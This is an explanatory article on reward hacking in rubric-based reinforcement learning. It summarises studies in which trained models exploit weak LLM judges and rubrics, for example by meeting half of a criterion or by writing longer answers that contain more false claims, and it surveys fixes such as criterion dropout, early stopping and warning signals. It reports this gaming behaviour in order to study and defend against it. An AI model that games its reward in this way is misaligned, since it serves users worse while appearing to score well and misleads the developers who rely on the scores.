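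Suppose that 10 of every 100 letters press the landlord to name a day, 2 only seem to, and 88 don't. A judge that credits the first 12 is wrong only about the 2 fakes, so it is 98% accurate. Training then makes the credited letters more common until the other kind has disappeared. If both credited kinds grow in the same proportion, 2 in 12 letters are now fakes, and the same judge is 83% accurate. The share of fakes will be higher if they are easier to learn because one stock phrase works for every landlord. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for training that raises an imperfect reward while lowering what the reward stands for.

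In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the weighted share of the judge's newly credited criteria that three frontier models all rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical | Science |
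|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the three models on 82.9% of the medical criteria and wrongly credited only 10.3%. But its errors made up a much larger share of what the trained model learned. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

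About a third of the weaker judge's mistakes came from marking a two-part criterion as met when the response met only one part, such as when a letter named the fault but didn't give a day. It also inferred things the response never stated and accepted responses because they were on the right subject. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but only about a seventh as many. Splitting each two-part criterion into two separate criteria would prevent the most common mistake.

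### Agreement is not protection

*PReMISE* tests a criterion before anyone trains on it. One model writes a response meant to score highly on the criterion while violating its intent, and a judge scores the response from 0 to 10. A third model, which doesn't see the score, decides whether the response is a trick. The *fool rate* is the share of attempts that score at least 7 and that the third model labels as tricks. The table compares this rate with agreement among three judges for six methods of writing rubrics. AgentEval writes rubrics from a description of the task, and the other five methods use preference data.

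| Source of the rubric | Agreement (alpha) | Fool rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 0.56 | 52% |
| *PReMISE*, before repairs | 0.53 | 46% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 50% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 44% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% |

The first two methods have almost the same agreement but very different fool rates, and the method with the lowest agreement was the hardest to fool. Judges can agree on a score because the criterion depends on an obvious feature, which may also be easy to fake. Across the six methods, agreement and fool rate correlate at about 0.4, so methods with higher agreement were, if anything, easier to fool, but six methods are too few to establish a trend.

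Auto-Rubric's low rate may be partly an artefact, since its criteria apply to only about 3% of prompts and may be hard for any response to satisfy. The third model's decisions are also imperfect, since the majority of human annotators agreed 72.7% of the time when it called a response a trick. No model in the study was trained on any of these rubrics, so the fool rates measure an attack by a model that has read the criterion, whereas a model in training finds weaknesses by trial and error.

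### Longer and worse answers

A model can also exploit a rubric even when the judge applies it correctly. After the medical training with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare the trained model's responses with those of the untrained model. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

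The rubrics help explain this result. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check whether it is true or leaves something out carried 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that responses satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Listing what a letter to a landlord should contain is much easier than listing every way it could ramble or mislead.

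Rating conciseness separately may have made the judges notice length more. Still, graders more often err in favour of long responses, so that bias can't explain why they chose the untrained model.

An overall reward has no list of criteria to exploit, but a model can still raise it by doing whatever pleased the graders. Leo Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that as training continues against a reward model, quality as measured by a better reward model rises and then falls. In the checklist study, training with Skywork raised the model's AlpacaEval win rate by 11.3 points before adjustment for length but only 5.3 points after it, so roughly half the gain was associated with longer answers. On Arena-Hard, however, adjusting for style increased Skywork's gain from 3.8 to 7.5 points, so that gain can't have come mainly from style.

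### Penalties and minimum requirements

Adding penalties may not fix a rubric that rewards only content. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics included "pitfall" criteria for common mistakes, but removing them left the HealthBench score at 37.2%. The researchers suggest that a model writing a rubric can't easily foresee how another model will fail. Their instructions were probably also part of the problem. Each pitfall had to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", so many of them penalised an omission, which is another way of rewarding content.

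In early runs, the model trained by Viswanathan and colleagues sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. To penalize this, they added an item to every checklist, with the maximum weight, requiring the response to address the request directly, without irrelevant material and in a suitable tone. They don't report the effect of this item separately. Since it entered the weighted average like any other, a response could fail it and make up the loss on other items.

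A minimum requirement prevents this, but in GRPO it can also weaken the signal from other criteria. Suppose the group contains Responses A, B and F and the threatening Response D, which names the fault and a day and so earns 5/7 under the weighted sum. F's advantage is then +1.61 and B's is −1.15. If the threat reduces D's reward to 0, D's advantage falls from −0.23 to −1.57, as it should. But this also lowers the group's mean reward and widens the spread, so B's advantage rises to 0 and F's falls to +1.18. From that group, the model learns strongly to avoid the threat but learns nothing from B's missing date. This matters little if threats are rare, but a requirement that many letters fail will slow learning on the main criterion.

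*PReMISE* measures such repairs best, although only on written attacks. Its edits include lists of things not to reward, caps on the score, and rules that stop a strength from offsetting a particular fault. Together they lowered the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges barely changed (0.53 to 0.52). Allowing agreement to fall further, to 0.49, lowered the fool rate to 29.9%. *RubricArmor* (2026) likewise repairs rubrics before training begins.

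### Changing the criteria during training

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. All the responses to a prompt faced the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stayed comparable. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose tokens cost at least 20 times as much, graded the responses every 20 steps as a check. These are the check scores for an eight-billion-parameter model:

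| Criteria ignored | Medical: best score | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On the science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria ignored. Smaller models usually benefited too, though one gained nothing on the medical questions when it trained with half the criteria.

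Randomly dropping criteria works less well when the criteria repeat one another. If three criteria reward the same trick and the program drops each independently with a probability of 0.5, the trick goes unrewarded only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which removes the trick's reward half the time, and report a further improvement. Neither version can protect a grade based on one criterion, since dropping it leaves nothing to score.

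Another approach is to write new criteria as the model changes. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work that derives new criteria by comparing responses during training. They recommend testing this approach against the failures they found, but didn't do so themselves.

### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping helped more than dropout in the science experiment. The model trained on the full rubric reached 67.5% at its best, ten points above the late average of the best dropout run. Picking the highest of about thirty scores inflates that result a little, but not by ten points. However, the reward doesn't show when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the reward was still at or near its highest value at the end, long after the three frontier models' scores had peaked.

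Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's own prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much the probability the model assigned to those responses fell when the rubric was removed. This drop shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric by default. In all four main runs, the drop was smallest within 100 steps of when the frontier models' score peaked. They trained each configuration only once, so the timing may vary more than this suggests.

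Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to test such warnings. They give the judge a known bias, train a model against that judge and identify when the model begins to exploit the bias. For the landlord letter, the developer could tell the judge to add a point for the phrase "as always", then see how soon a warning method detects that the phrase is becoming more common.

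A developer without such tools can save a copy of the model at intervals and have the letting agent compare letters from each copy with letters from the previous copy. With fifty comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is about seven points, so only a large change would be clear. If the reward keeps rising while the agent begins to prefer the older letters, the developer should return to the last copy the agent favoured and read the newer letters to find out what the judge was rewarding.
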